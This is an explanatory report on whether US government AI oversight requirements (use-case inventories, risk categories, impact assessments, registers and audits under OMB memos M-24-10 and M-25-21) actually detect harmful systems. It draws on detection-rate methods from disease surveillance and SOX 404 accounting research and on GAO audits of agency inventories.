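# Do more AI oversight requirements find more real risks?

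## The requirements placed on government AI, and the dispute over them

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, whose claim looks fraudulent, whom the police should question and which patients need a call. People cannot switch to another provider when a government gets such a decision wrong, so governments have written rules for their own use of AI, separate from the rules they set for companies. The rules vary by country but draw on the same five instruments: inventories, risk categories, impact assessments, public registers and audits. Few people doubt that some government AI does harm, but there is disagreement about whether these instruments find it.

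### The five instruments

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET programme can illustrate all five. It uses predictive models to identify veterans at raised risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the models draw on health records and code race explicitly.

An AI use case inventory is a yearly list of the AI systems an agency uses or is developing. In the United States, the agency's own staff compile it under a chief AI officer and send it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are managed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set December 22, 2025 as the date for that year's list and January 28, 2026 for a public version. An inventory should reveal systems that an agency's leaders did not know about. For REACH VET,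 it would show that the models exist, what they are for, who built them and what data they use.

A risk category determines how much further scrutiny a system gets. Officials assign it before deployment and should revisit it when the system or its use changes. It should identify the few systems that deserve most of the reviewers' time. The current American category is "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient risk assessment.

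An impact assessment is a written analysis of the harm a system could do and how the agency will reduce it. The office that wants the system normally writes the assessment before anyone relies on the system, and a colleague from outside the project reviews it. The assessment should reveal problems while they are still easy to fix, for example that the suicide models work less well for women or that veterans the models miss get no other check. The privacy impact assessment (PIA) is an older, narrower version that agencies must complete only for systems that handle personal data.

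An algorithm register is a public catalogue of the algorithms a government uses. Agencies write the entries, ideally by the time a system goes live, for people outside government, including those affected, their lawyers, reporters and researchers. A register should let a veteran find out that a model played a part in the phone call. The United States has no separate register. Agencies instead post the public version of their inventories, so one document has to serve both managers and citizens.

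An audit is an examination by someone who neither built nor runs the system, such as a national audit office, an inspector general or a hired firm. It usually comes after the system has been running for a while and should show whether the earlier documents were true. Some auditors read those documents, while others test the system itself, for instance by comparing the models' error rates for black and white veterans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, published questions and procedures for such work in 2021, according to its *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). They cover governance, data, performance and monitoring.

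### How the requirements accumulated in the United States

The oldest requirements predate the debate over government AI. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to publish a notice of every "system of records", a file from which staff retrieve information by a person's name or number. The E-Government Act of 2002 added the privacy impact assessment (PIA). According to the Justice Department's *E-Government Act of 2002*, agencies must conduct one when they develop or buy technology that collects, maintains or disseminates identifiable information, or when they substantially change an existing system. The PIA must state how the agency will use and secure the information, who will receive it, what chance people have to consent, and whether the agency is creating a system of records under the 1974 Act. Agencies publish the PIA unless doing so would raise security concerns or disclose classified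 or sensitive information, according to the Commerce Department's *Privacy Impact Assessments* page. Nextgov's *Are e-gov act’s privacy reviews a hollow demand?* questioned the requirement in January 2003, weeks after the law passed.

The AI inventory began with President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, signed on December 3, 2020. Agencies published their first lists in June 2022, according to the Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*. That December, Congress wrote the inventory into law with the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The legal requirement runs for five years from early 2023, so it lapses in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

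Besides having agencies list their AI applications, the 2020 order set common principles they had to follow when they designed, bought or used AI. It also required them to plan how to bring each listed application into line with the order or retire it. In March 2024, following an executive order by President Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, set specific safeguards for riskier systems. It defined two risk categories, rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI, and set minimum practices for them. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the practices or stop using the systems.

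President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025 and called for a revision of the memo, and on April 3 OMB replaced it with M-25-21. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the new minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using any that fell short. The two memos compare as follows.

| Matter | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI only |
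| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data; no use of the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, impacts, costs and the reviewer's comments; signature of the person who accepts the risk |
| Independent review | Chief AI officer, oversight board or another suitable office with no part in development | Any reviewer inside the agency with no part in development |
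| Human review of running systems | At least yearly, with fresh real-world tests | Periodic, where feasible |
| Discrimination | Tests for disparities between demographic groups; end of use if the agency cannot mitigate unlawful discrimination | Account of potential civil rights impacts in the assessment; monitoring for violations, where feasible |
| Duties to the person affected | Notice of an adverse decision, human review, a way to opt out | Human review and appeal |
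| Pilots | No exemption for real-world use | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Taking a listed use out of the category | Chief AI officer only, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, with written notice to the chief AI officer |

Commentators have read the change in opposite ways, each correctly describing a different part of the text. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) emphasises that the chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories, and pre-deployment testing and assessment survived. Langevin emphasises a move from preventing discrimination in advance to offering remedies afterwards. OMB left agencies' internal oversight processes largely intact but cut most of what agencies owed directly to individuals. Both commentators also report looser or tighter rules for waivers, which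 let a chief AI officer excuse a system from a practice. The memos do not support this, since the test for a waiver is worded the same in both and M-24-10 already required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December 2025, set contract terms for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and required agencies to let staff report outputs that breach the principles. It expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. In August 2026 the government's personnel office narrowed the reach of the rules by advising that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies have also been changing their terminology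 since an executive order of September 29, 2026. The Commerce Department, for example, now calls its list of AI uses the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, though the duty to keep the list is unchanged.

In July 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements across five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. That count overstates the oversight burden on any one agency because it includes things like funding research institutes. The total has also fallen at times, since the Biden order alone contained more than 100 requirements before its repeal. The number of requirements may be less of a problem than how they fit together. Langevin reports that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase the risk and impact assessments should happen.

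Other governments have used different instruments. Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate administrative decisions. It last amended the directive behind this requirement in 2025. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, which public bodies fill in as a matter of policy, without a general statutory duty. The United Kingdom extended its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public entries, to all central government departments in 2024, also by policy. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights and to register those systems in an EU database. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing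 them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Three positions on what the requirements do

The best-known version of the complaint about ritual is in *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a British professor of accounting. Auditors seldom have time to inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its system of controls, and the organisation learns to produce controls that auditors can inspect. Power saw two ways this could go wrong. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from the real work, which carries on as before, or they may do what they can document at the expense of what is useful. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, an American law professor, makes the related argument that administrative lawyers who distrust an agency turn to more procedural rules, and rarely count the time and staff those rules take up or the projects abandoned because of them.

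Neither Power nor Bagley was writing about AI, but the argument applies easily to it, and the Trump administration has made a similar one. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". The form for the 2025 inventory suggests why someone might worry that compliance becomes a ritual. OMB asked agencies with high-impact systems in full use nine questions about risk management, seven of them multiple choice. One of the seven is whether the agency has completed an impact assessment, and an official can truthfully answer yes without having learned anything from the assessment.

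If Power is right, the record should be full of completed forms that could describe almost any system and assessments written after the decision to deploy. It should contain hardly any cases in which an agency altered or stopped a system because of what a form revealed. Serious failures should instead come to light through lawsuits, reporters and staff complaints. Bagley's argument also implies that harmless and useful projects should wait in the same queue as dangerous ones, and that the few people able to test a system should be spending their days on documents.

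In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for the outcome. Oversight can worsen this problem, because each additional person who signs off gives the others a little more reason to assume that someone else did the checking. Under M-25-21, a high-impact system may involve the office that wants it, an independent reviewer, the chief AI officer, the official who accepts the risk, and a governance board with members for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights. GAO counted ten more oversight and advisory groups above the agencies.

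Someone can hold this view without wanting fewer safeguards, and might want the same tests plus one person with the authority to halt the system. OMB moved some way in that direction when it required a signature from whoever accepts the risk, though the signer can also become one more person sharing responsibility. If this view is right, we should find failed systems with all their approvals in order, reviewers' warnings that nobody answered, and inquiries that blame a gap between offices. Adding another reviewer should do little to raise the detection rate, the share of harmful systems that oversight identifies in time to act, and might lower it.

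Civil-society groups and audit offices argue that officials who must answer a question about harm before signing a contract will sometimes discover that they can't, and that outsiders can't challenge a system they have never heard of. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, made the second argument central to its 2018 proposal for algorithmic impact assessments at public agencies, which included a period for the public to contest them. When OMB issued M-24-10, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called it "an important step, but only a step", and the ACLU wanted similar limits for the national security agencies and state governments that the memo did not cover. Audit offices also have a professional stake, since auditors have little to hold an agency to without written requirements. Defenders can accept that some forms are empty and still argue that mandatory assessments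 and outside review find problems that voluntary efforts would miss.

If that claim is true, some systems should come to light only because an official had to list them, and some projects should be changed or cancelled between assessment and launch. Reporters, litigants and auditors should cite inventory and register entries when they expose problems. Where the rules do not apply, in defence, intelligence and the pilots now exempt under M-25-21, problems should be discovered later and do more damage. The two positions also predict different results from the switch between the two memos. If the old duty to test for disparities between demographic groups led officials to look for them, agencies should now be catching fewer before people are hurt. If the duty was only a formality, removing it should have reduced paperwork without affecting how many disparities agencies catch.

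## How to tell whether a requirement finds risks

The three positions differ on how many harmful systems oversight catches, but most published figures are counts of documents. Agencies report how many systems they have listed and how many assessments they have finished, and people on every side cite those totals as if they measured harm found or prevented.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs writes an impact assessment for the REACH VET suicide models. The weakest evidence that the requirement finds risks is that the assessment exists, which an inspector can easily confirm. A complete assessment is better evidence, though staff could have copied the answers from another system's form. An assessment that identifies a risk, such as the models missing more women than men, is stronger evidence if a test then confirms the risk. The strongest evidence is that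 someone acted on the risk, by correcting the models or by giving the women they miss another check.

An agency can stop at any of these levels. Official statistics mostly describe existence and completeness, and they are not always reliable. The State Department once reported PIA coverage of 151 percent. New York City shows how easily the levels get confused. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Both statements can be true. The record number may mean that agencies disclose more of the tools they use, or only that they use more tools, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many are missing from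 the report.

Public health officials depend on doctors and laboratories to report cases of disease, and they have had to evaluate these reporting systems for decades. Under 2001 guidelines from the CDC, the US disease-control agency, evaluators can use the share of blank answers on reporting forms as a quick check of data quality. To learn whether the answers are true, they have to compare a sample with medical records or interview patients. They must also describe what officials did in response to the data.

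A complete document can be far from sound. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of an audit by the comptroller. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews used the posted audits to check only whether employers had met the terms of the law, and a hiring tool with a flawless posting could still discriminate.

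### Detection, false alarms and timeliness

The detection rate does not count false alarms, which are harmless systems that reviewers treat as harmful. False alarms are usually reported as a share of all the systems reviewers flag. For example, a government might have 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 would hurt people if left alone. If reviewers flag 30 systems and 10 of those are harmful, their detection rate is 10 percent and two thirds of their flags are false alarms. They have also judged 890 of the 1,000 systems correctly, but this 89 percent success rate is misleading, because reviewers who flagged nothing would have scored 90 percent.

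Epidemiologists use the same two measures, which they call sensitivity and predictive value positive (the share of reported cases that are real). The CDC warns that a gain in sensitivity may lower the predictive value. When nurses investigate every reported case of hepatitis A, for example, false reports send them to people who don't have it. A broader definition of high-impact AI would likewise cover more harmful systems and more harmless ones. Bagley's complaint about procedure is mostly about false alarms, while civil-society groups worry mostly about misses, so a good result on one measure will not satisfy both.

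Timeliness is how quickly one step follows another, especially how soon after a harm starts someone able to stop it finds out. The CDC cites a study of Shigella, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in which officials learned of the typical case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. An accurate audit of a benefits system has the same weakness if it arrives two years after the system began cutting people off.

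The guidelines also include a small example of how to judge an additional requirement. In 1983, health officials in Kentucky began contacting doctors to ask about hepatitis A instead of waiting for reports. This cost $3,764 in staff time and $535 in telephone bills. It found nine cases that waiting for reports would have missed, and officials prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. The evaluation compared the new practice with what would have happened without it. An evaluation of a new AI assessment form could make the same comparison by estimating how many harmful systems the form revealed that existing checks would have missed.

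### A chain of four rates

Oversight catches a harmful system only if four things happen. Someone has to list the system, an official has to rate it high-risk, a reviewer has to assess it well enough to see the harm, and a person with authority has to act on the finding in time. The detection rate is therefore a product:

detection rate = share listed × share rated high-risk × share assessed competently × share acted on

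In an invented example with 100 harmful systems and rates of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, agencies list 70 of the systems, officials rate 42 of those high-risk, reviewers see the harm in 21, and someone acts on 10.5. The agencies could still truthfully report that they had completed assessments for all 42, a completion rate of 100 percent.

| Invented case | Listed | Rated high-risk | Assessed competently | Acted on | Caught, of 100 |
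|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| New form improves assessments | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12.6 |
| Better listing, no new form | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| New form, and owners relabel | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.45 |

The new form catches about two more harmful systems in every 100 if it improves assessments and changes nothing else. Even if reviewers saw the harm in every system they assessed, oversight would catch only 21, because it would still miss the other 79 at the other three steps. Better listing catches more than the new form because it raises the listing rate by 20 points, while the form raises the assessment rate by only 10. If each rate rose by 10 points, better listing would bring the total to 12 and the form would catch more, because a one-point increase helps most where the rate is lowest. Oversight would need all four rates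 to be about 0.84 to catch half of all harmful systems.

In the last row, some owners anticipate the longer form and argue their systems out of the high-risk category. The form multiplies the number of harmful systems caught by 1.2, but relabelling multiplies it by 0.75, so the government catches fewer than before it added the form. The break-even rating share is 0.5. A form that improves assessments by a fifth reduces the number caught if it drives more than one in six of the harmful systems out of the category.

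Epidemiologists have long used this kind of chain to estimate how many infections they miss. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) illustrate it in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* with an example in which 90 percent of infected people have symptoms, 60 percent of those see a doctor, and the health system reports 55 percent of those who do. Each reported case then stands for about 3.4 infections. For real diseases, they found that the correction varied so much by disease, country, age and sex that a figure from one setting could mislead in another. The same caution applies to AI oversight, since a rate measured at one agency may not hold at another. Gibbons and colleagues also note that reporting is often more complete where the law requires it, which gives some support to the case for mandatory duties.

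Analysts can multiply the rates without assuming they are independent if they measure each rate only among the systems that got through the previous step. They do assume independence when they combine averages from different agencies, or when they change one rate and hold the others fixed, as in the table.

Averages mislead when the same offices do everything well or everything badly. If half of the 100 harmful systems are at careful agencies with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and half are at careless ones with rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the averages are the same as at the starting point. But oversight now catches about 18.5 systems, 17.6 of them at the careful agencies. A uniform requirement can therefore do most of its good at the agencies that need it least. For example, if a form raised assessment quality by ten percentage points everywhere, oversight would catch 2.5 more systems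 at the careful agencies and 0.3 more at the careless ones.

The other failure can arise when the missing systems differ from the listed ones. Offices may leave a system off the list because it is contentious, and they will probably resist a high-risk rating for it too. If officials give that rating to only 0.3 of the 20 newly listed systems, better listing catches 12 in total, and the new form is the better choice after all. Listing more systems also leaves reviewers less time for each. The chain is much more useful for finding out which rate an argument depends on than for forecasting a number.

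### Why the true rate is seldom known

To calculate a detection rate, an evaluator needs the total number of harmful systems, including the ones nobody found, and no agency's files contain that number. For disease, the CDC says evaluators usually need data from outside the reporting system, such as medical records. Evaluators can also compare two separate searches, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose an agency's own staff find 20 faulty systems and outside testers find 15, with 10 on both lists. The staff found two thirds of the testers' 15. If they also found two thirds of all faulty systems, there are about 30, five of which neither group has found. The estimate tends to be too low because both searches find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

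Prevented harm is even harder to trace. A manager who reads the questions on an assessment form, realises that the answers would be embarrassing and drops the project may never create a record. An evaluator who counts the projects that agencies cancelled after an assessment will miss this one. The record therefore understates what a requirement achieves, but nobody can say by how much, so a defender who credits the form with unseen cancellations is guessing.

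Agencies also assess their own AI systems. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and it carries out some risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to Route Fifty. The office with the most to lose from a bad rating is often the only source of information about the system. In the hiring case, the city's single finding looked like good compliance until someone else repeated the review.

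Auditors can get around some of this by planting a known number of test cases. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to check how complaints about hiring tools reached the enforcement agency. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. This rate covers only one step in the process, but it limits the later steps because the agency cannot respond to complaints it never receives.

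### Measuring detection in company accounts

Corporate accounting comes closer to a true detection rate, because companies that publish wrong accounts sometimes have to correct them in public. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals. Section 404 (SOX 404) requires managers to report each year on whether their internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, are effective. Auditors give their own opinion. Both must disclose any material weakness, meaning a defect that could let a significant error go unnoticed. As with an AI impact assessment, people with an interest in the answer must state in writing whether their organisation has a problem.

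Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors they could link to weak controls, and looked up the control reports issued with the original accounts. According to Janssen (2018), in *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms*, a master's thesis that extended their study, they checked the restatements by hand, confirmed a weakness in 78 percent of cases and dropped the rest. Every company left in the sample therefore had a weakness to report, but only 32.4 percent had reported one while the accounts were wrong. The others and their auditors had declared the controls effective, and the share that gave a warning fell over time.

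Rice and Weber caution that the figure may not hold for companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. Their sample leaves out companies that found, disclosed and fixed a weakness before any error reached the accounts, which are the rule's successes. It also leaves out companies whose errors never came to light. Including these would shift the figure in the opposite direction from including the successes.

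The analysis of which companies disclosed a weakness is as useful as the disclosure rate. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to disclose one, as were those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Disclosure was more likely when the auditors had put in more effort or when the managers or auditors had recently changed. Some companies had evidently failed to see the weakness, while others had reasons to keep quiet about it, and better questions help only the first group.

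Disclosing a weakness could also hurt a company and its managers. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a follow-up in which Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had warned of weaknesses in their financial controls and 525 had not, though 314 of the silent companies admitted a weakness once they restated. The companies that had given warning were 5 to 10 percent more likely to be sued by shareholders and 15 to 26 percent more likely to replace a top executive. Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that the earlier disclosure made it hard for managers to claim that they had not known. An official who writes down that a model may discriminate takes a similar risk, since the record could later be used as evidence that the agency knew.

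The number of disclosed weaknesses had fallen for years, and regulators did not know whether controls had improved or companies had stopped admitting to problems. The follow-up makes it likely that unreported problems explain part of the fall. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a House financial services panel that two decades of the rule had produced controls designed for "auditability rather than effectiveness", which is Power's argument applied to accounts. A falling count of problems in AI assessments would be just as ambiguous.

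In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how much fraud ordinary scrutiny misses. They studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies before it collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. These clients had to find new auditors while reporters and investors searched them for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, then compared how often frauds that began before the scandal came to light in each group. For example, if old frauds surfaced at 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny would be revealing at most a third of frauds.

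Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was that 33 percent of frauds come to light, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The true share is probably lower, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds too. They counted only frauds already under way, which kept deterrence out of the calculation. "Fraud" here includes accounting misstatements and allegations that never reached a verdict. Rice and Weber also arrived at about a third, but this is a coincidence, since they measured how often companies admit a weakness, not how often misconduct comes out by any route.

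Auditors could use both designs on government AI. They could start from systems that courts or reporters have shown to be harmful and find the step where oversight missed the harm in each, though this would cover only the harms that became known. Or they could draw systems at random from an inventory, including those rated low-risk, test them thoroughly and compare the results with the agency's files. Random testing costs more, but it would show how many harmful systems officials had rated as safe.

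## Listing the systems in use

Auditors who pick systems at random from an agency's inventory can test only the systems the agency has listed. Since the first American inventories appeared in 2022, auditors, academics and reporters have checked enough of them to show which kinds of systems agencies leave out.

### How an agency compiles its list

Each inventory entry describes a use of AI, not a piece of software. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. A chatbot that two offices use for unrelated purposes should therefore appear twice, while one entry may cover several models that serve a single purpose. Agencies must include AI that a contractor supplies and AI inside a larger product. They list uses in development, in pilots and in full operation, and when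 they end a use, they must report it as retired once before removing it. Staff who are unsure whether a use belongs in the inventory should include it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lists its AI projects. Once managers in a business unit approve resources for a project, the team responsible must enter it in an internal inventory and update the entry at least once a year. A small governance team helps owners with their entries and checks for sensitive details. The IRS sends its list to the Treasury Department, which reports to OMB and publishes a version without the entries it may withhold. OMB then merges all agencies' public lists into one file.

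Staff fill in up to 23 fields for an ordinary use. For high-impact systems, they also answer nine risk-management questions. The fields cover the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its vendor, the data behind it, whether it involves identifiable personal information, and which demographic variables the model uses. An accurate entry for REACH VET would disclose that its suicide-risk models include race.

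Agencies leave AI that is part of a national security system out of their lists. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from these rules, but the Defense Department has worked on its own list. GAO reported in March 2022 that the department had no high-level plan for making that list comprehensive, and by November 2023 the department had not fully carried out GAO's recommendations. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the agency wants to build a particular application for its own use, has approved the work for use in its operations, or already lets the AI significantly influence decisions about individuals.

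For 20 common uses of AI, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, an agency only has to certify that the use exists. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) contains only these certifications. It lists Microsoft's Copilot as the product for several of the tasks and gives the number of users as between 1 and 100. Certification avoids thousands of entries about uses like email, but a high-impact use still needs its own entry, so staff have to notice when a drafting tool has begun to shape decisions about people.

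Agencies may withhold an entry from the public if the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. The public list can still be much shorter than the internal one. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses on its internal list and considered 65 of them either exempt as research or too sensitive to publish.

### What the first checks found

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for the first round of inventories in late 2022, several months after the deadline. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had published nothing. That figure alone proves little, because the rules did not say whether an agency without AI had to file a notice. They therefore checked an earlier survey that had identified 49 agencies and sub-agencies using or trying out machine learning by 2019. Of these, 23 had published no inventory.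 Because the survey was three years old and used a narrower definition of AI, more than 49 probably had something to list.

Some agencies that published inventories left out systems they had already described elsewhere. Customs and Border Protection compares travellers' faces with stored photographs when they enter or leave the country. It had published six privacy impact assessments and a website about this programme, yet its department's inventory omitted the facial recognition service. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, although its fossil energy office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those projects may have ended or counted as exempt research, but Lawrence and colleagues thought 45 was implausibly low for the whole department.

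They blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and leadership more than deliberate resistance. They also suggested that an agency may disclose more when doing so helps it. The government's weather and ocean agency, for example, which listed 36 scientific uses, was showing the public why it needed more money for AI.

Vague definitions caused trouble inside agencies too. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023) found that NASA had three separate definitions of AI and that staff relied on their own understanding of the term. FedScoop reported the inspector general's conclusion that NASA could not accurately classify its AI tools or track its spending on them. IRS officials told GAO that government-wide guidance had required them to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Regression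 is a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data, and analysts used it long before anyone called it AI. An ordinary statistical model could therefore enter the inventory one year and leave it the next without changing.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was the first broad audit of the lists. It covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of these had reported 1,241 uses for fiscal year 2022, about 200 of which were in operation. Five agencies gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 submitted lists with gaps or errors. Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research projects, more than a fifth of all entries, although the instructions said to leave them out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" where the form required a stage of development because, officials said,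 none of the choices fit and there was no "other" option.

GAO compared the entries only with the instructions, which can reveal a blank field or a duplicate but not an unlisted system. The five agencies with complete entries, including the Justice Department, could therefore still have had incomplete lists. Even the entries improved slowly after the audit. When the Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, GAO found that gaps remained.

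### The systems that agencies missed

GAO searched more thoroughly in its IRS audit, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026, reading documents and interviewing officials to find AI that should have been on the list. The IRS had reported 10 uses in August 2022. GAO found 43 others that the IRS had started before that date but did not enter in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. If all 53 belonged on the first list, the IRS had listed about 19 percent of its AI. The true rate was probably higher, because some of the 43 would have been exempt from the public version. This is one of the few cases where a listing rate can be estimated. Delays continued after August 2022. The IRS began work in November 2022 on AI that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not list it until June 2025.

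The IRS left some AI tools off its list until auditors asked about them. It pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and officials said they had not known that the company was using AI. The criminal investigation unit had several contractor-supplied tools for gathering online information to build cases. Its officials found the 2024 instructions unclear about commercial products and worried about revealing investigative methods to people outside law enforcement. The IRS could be missing more tools, since it had not examined thousands of contracting documents. Procurement officials warned that a keyword search might overlook some because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology.

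GAO had found the same problem in June 2021, when it asked federal agencies with law enforcement officers about facial recognition. Twenty owned or used such systems, and some relied on systems belonging to states, local police or private companies. Of 14 agencies that used outside systems in criminal investigations, 13 did not know which ones their employees were using. Those agencies could not list the systems, so they could not assess whether they put people's privacy at risk or misidentified suspects. GAO recommended that all 13 start tracking the systems their employees used, and by November 2023 ten had done so.

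The known omissions include border facial recognition, identity checks on taxpayers, and tools for criminal investigation. These can do a person far more harm than a model that counts seabirds, which the Commerce Department did list. The pattern may partly reflect auditors' choice to examine sensitive areas. Still, agencies seem to have the most trouble listing AI that contractors run or that investigators want to keep quiet, and many systems that could hurt people fall into these groups. Agencies may therefore list a smaller share of potentially harmful systems than of all systems.

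The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory of its AI uses until March 12, 2026. GAO explained why in a report that May. From 2021 to 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report, but they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. The agency had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. In 2024 the SBA began to collect entries from the whole agency through a central form, and its internal list that year had 21 uses. It never published that list, and nobody could tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left without documenting their decisions.

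The *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, would add another requirement. It would order the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation and sets a 45-day deadline tied to an implementation plan. The SBA already had a legal duty to publish the list, but nobody there had the job of doing it, and as late as February 2026 the agency was still deciding how to fill that role. A bill that made the agency name someone would address the cause, whereas the agency could fail to produce another plan just as it failed to produce the list.

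The IRS's experience also shows how requiring detailed entries can conflict with getting every system listed. After staff cuts in 2025, its governance team suspended quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a business unit and a contact. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. GAO criticised the result, finding at least one fault in each of 62 entries, but the officials had a point. The governance team can still learn from a nearly empty entry that a system exists and whom to call, whereas an owner who faces a long form may put off listing the system.

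### Why the growth figures disagree

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase over the previous year at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 percent. Both percentages are correct, but they are calculated from different versions of the 2024 list. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024. OMB kept adding late submissions, and five weeks later the same page (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

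| Starting point | Agencies | Uses in 2024 | Rated rights- or safety-impacting | Uses in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 | 3,611 | 105% |
| January 23, 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 | 3,611 | 69% |
| January 23, 2025, leaving out NASA | 40 | 2,115 | 351 | 3,186 | 51% |

The Justice Department, the Transportation Department, the Education Department and the National Credit Union Administration account for the whole difference of 376 uses. The Justice Department added 240, and had rated 124 of them as affecting rights or safety. Anyone who treated the December version as final missed more than a third of the systems that agencies considered risky, including all of the Justice Department's.

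The last row differs because of NASA, which reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. The 2025 count made it the second-largest reported user of AI in the civilian government. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development projects, citing changed reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list. It had also reported 390 uses for 2022, and GAO faulted that list for including research.

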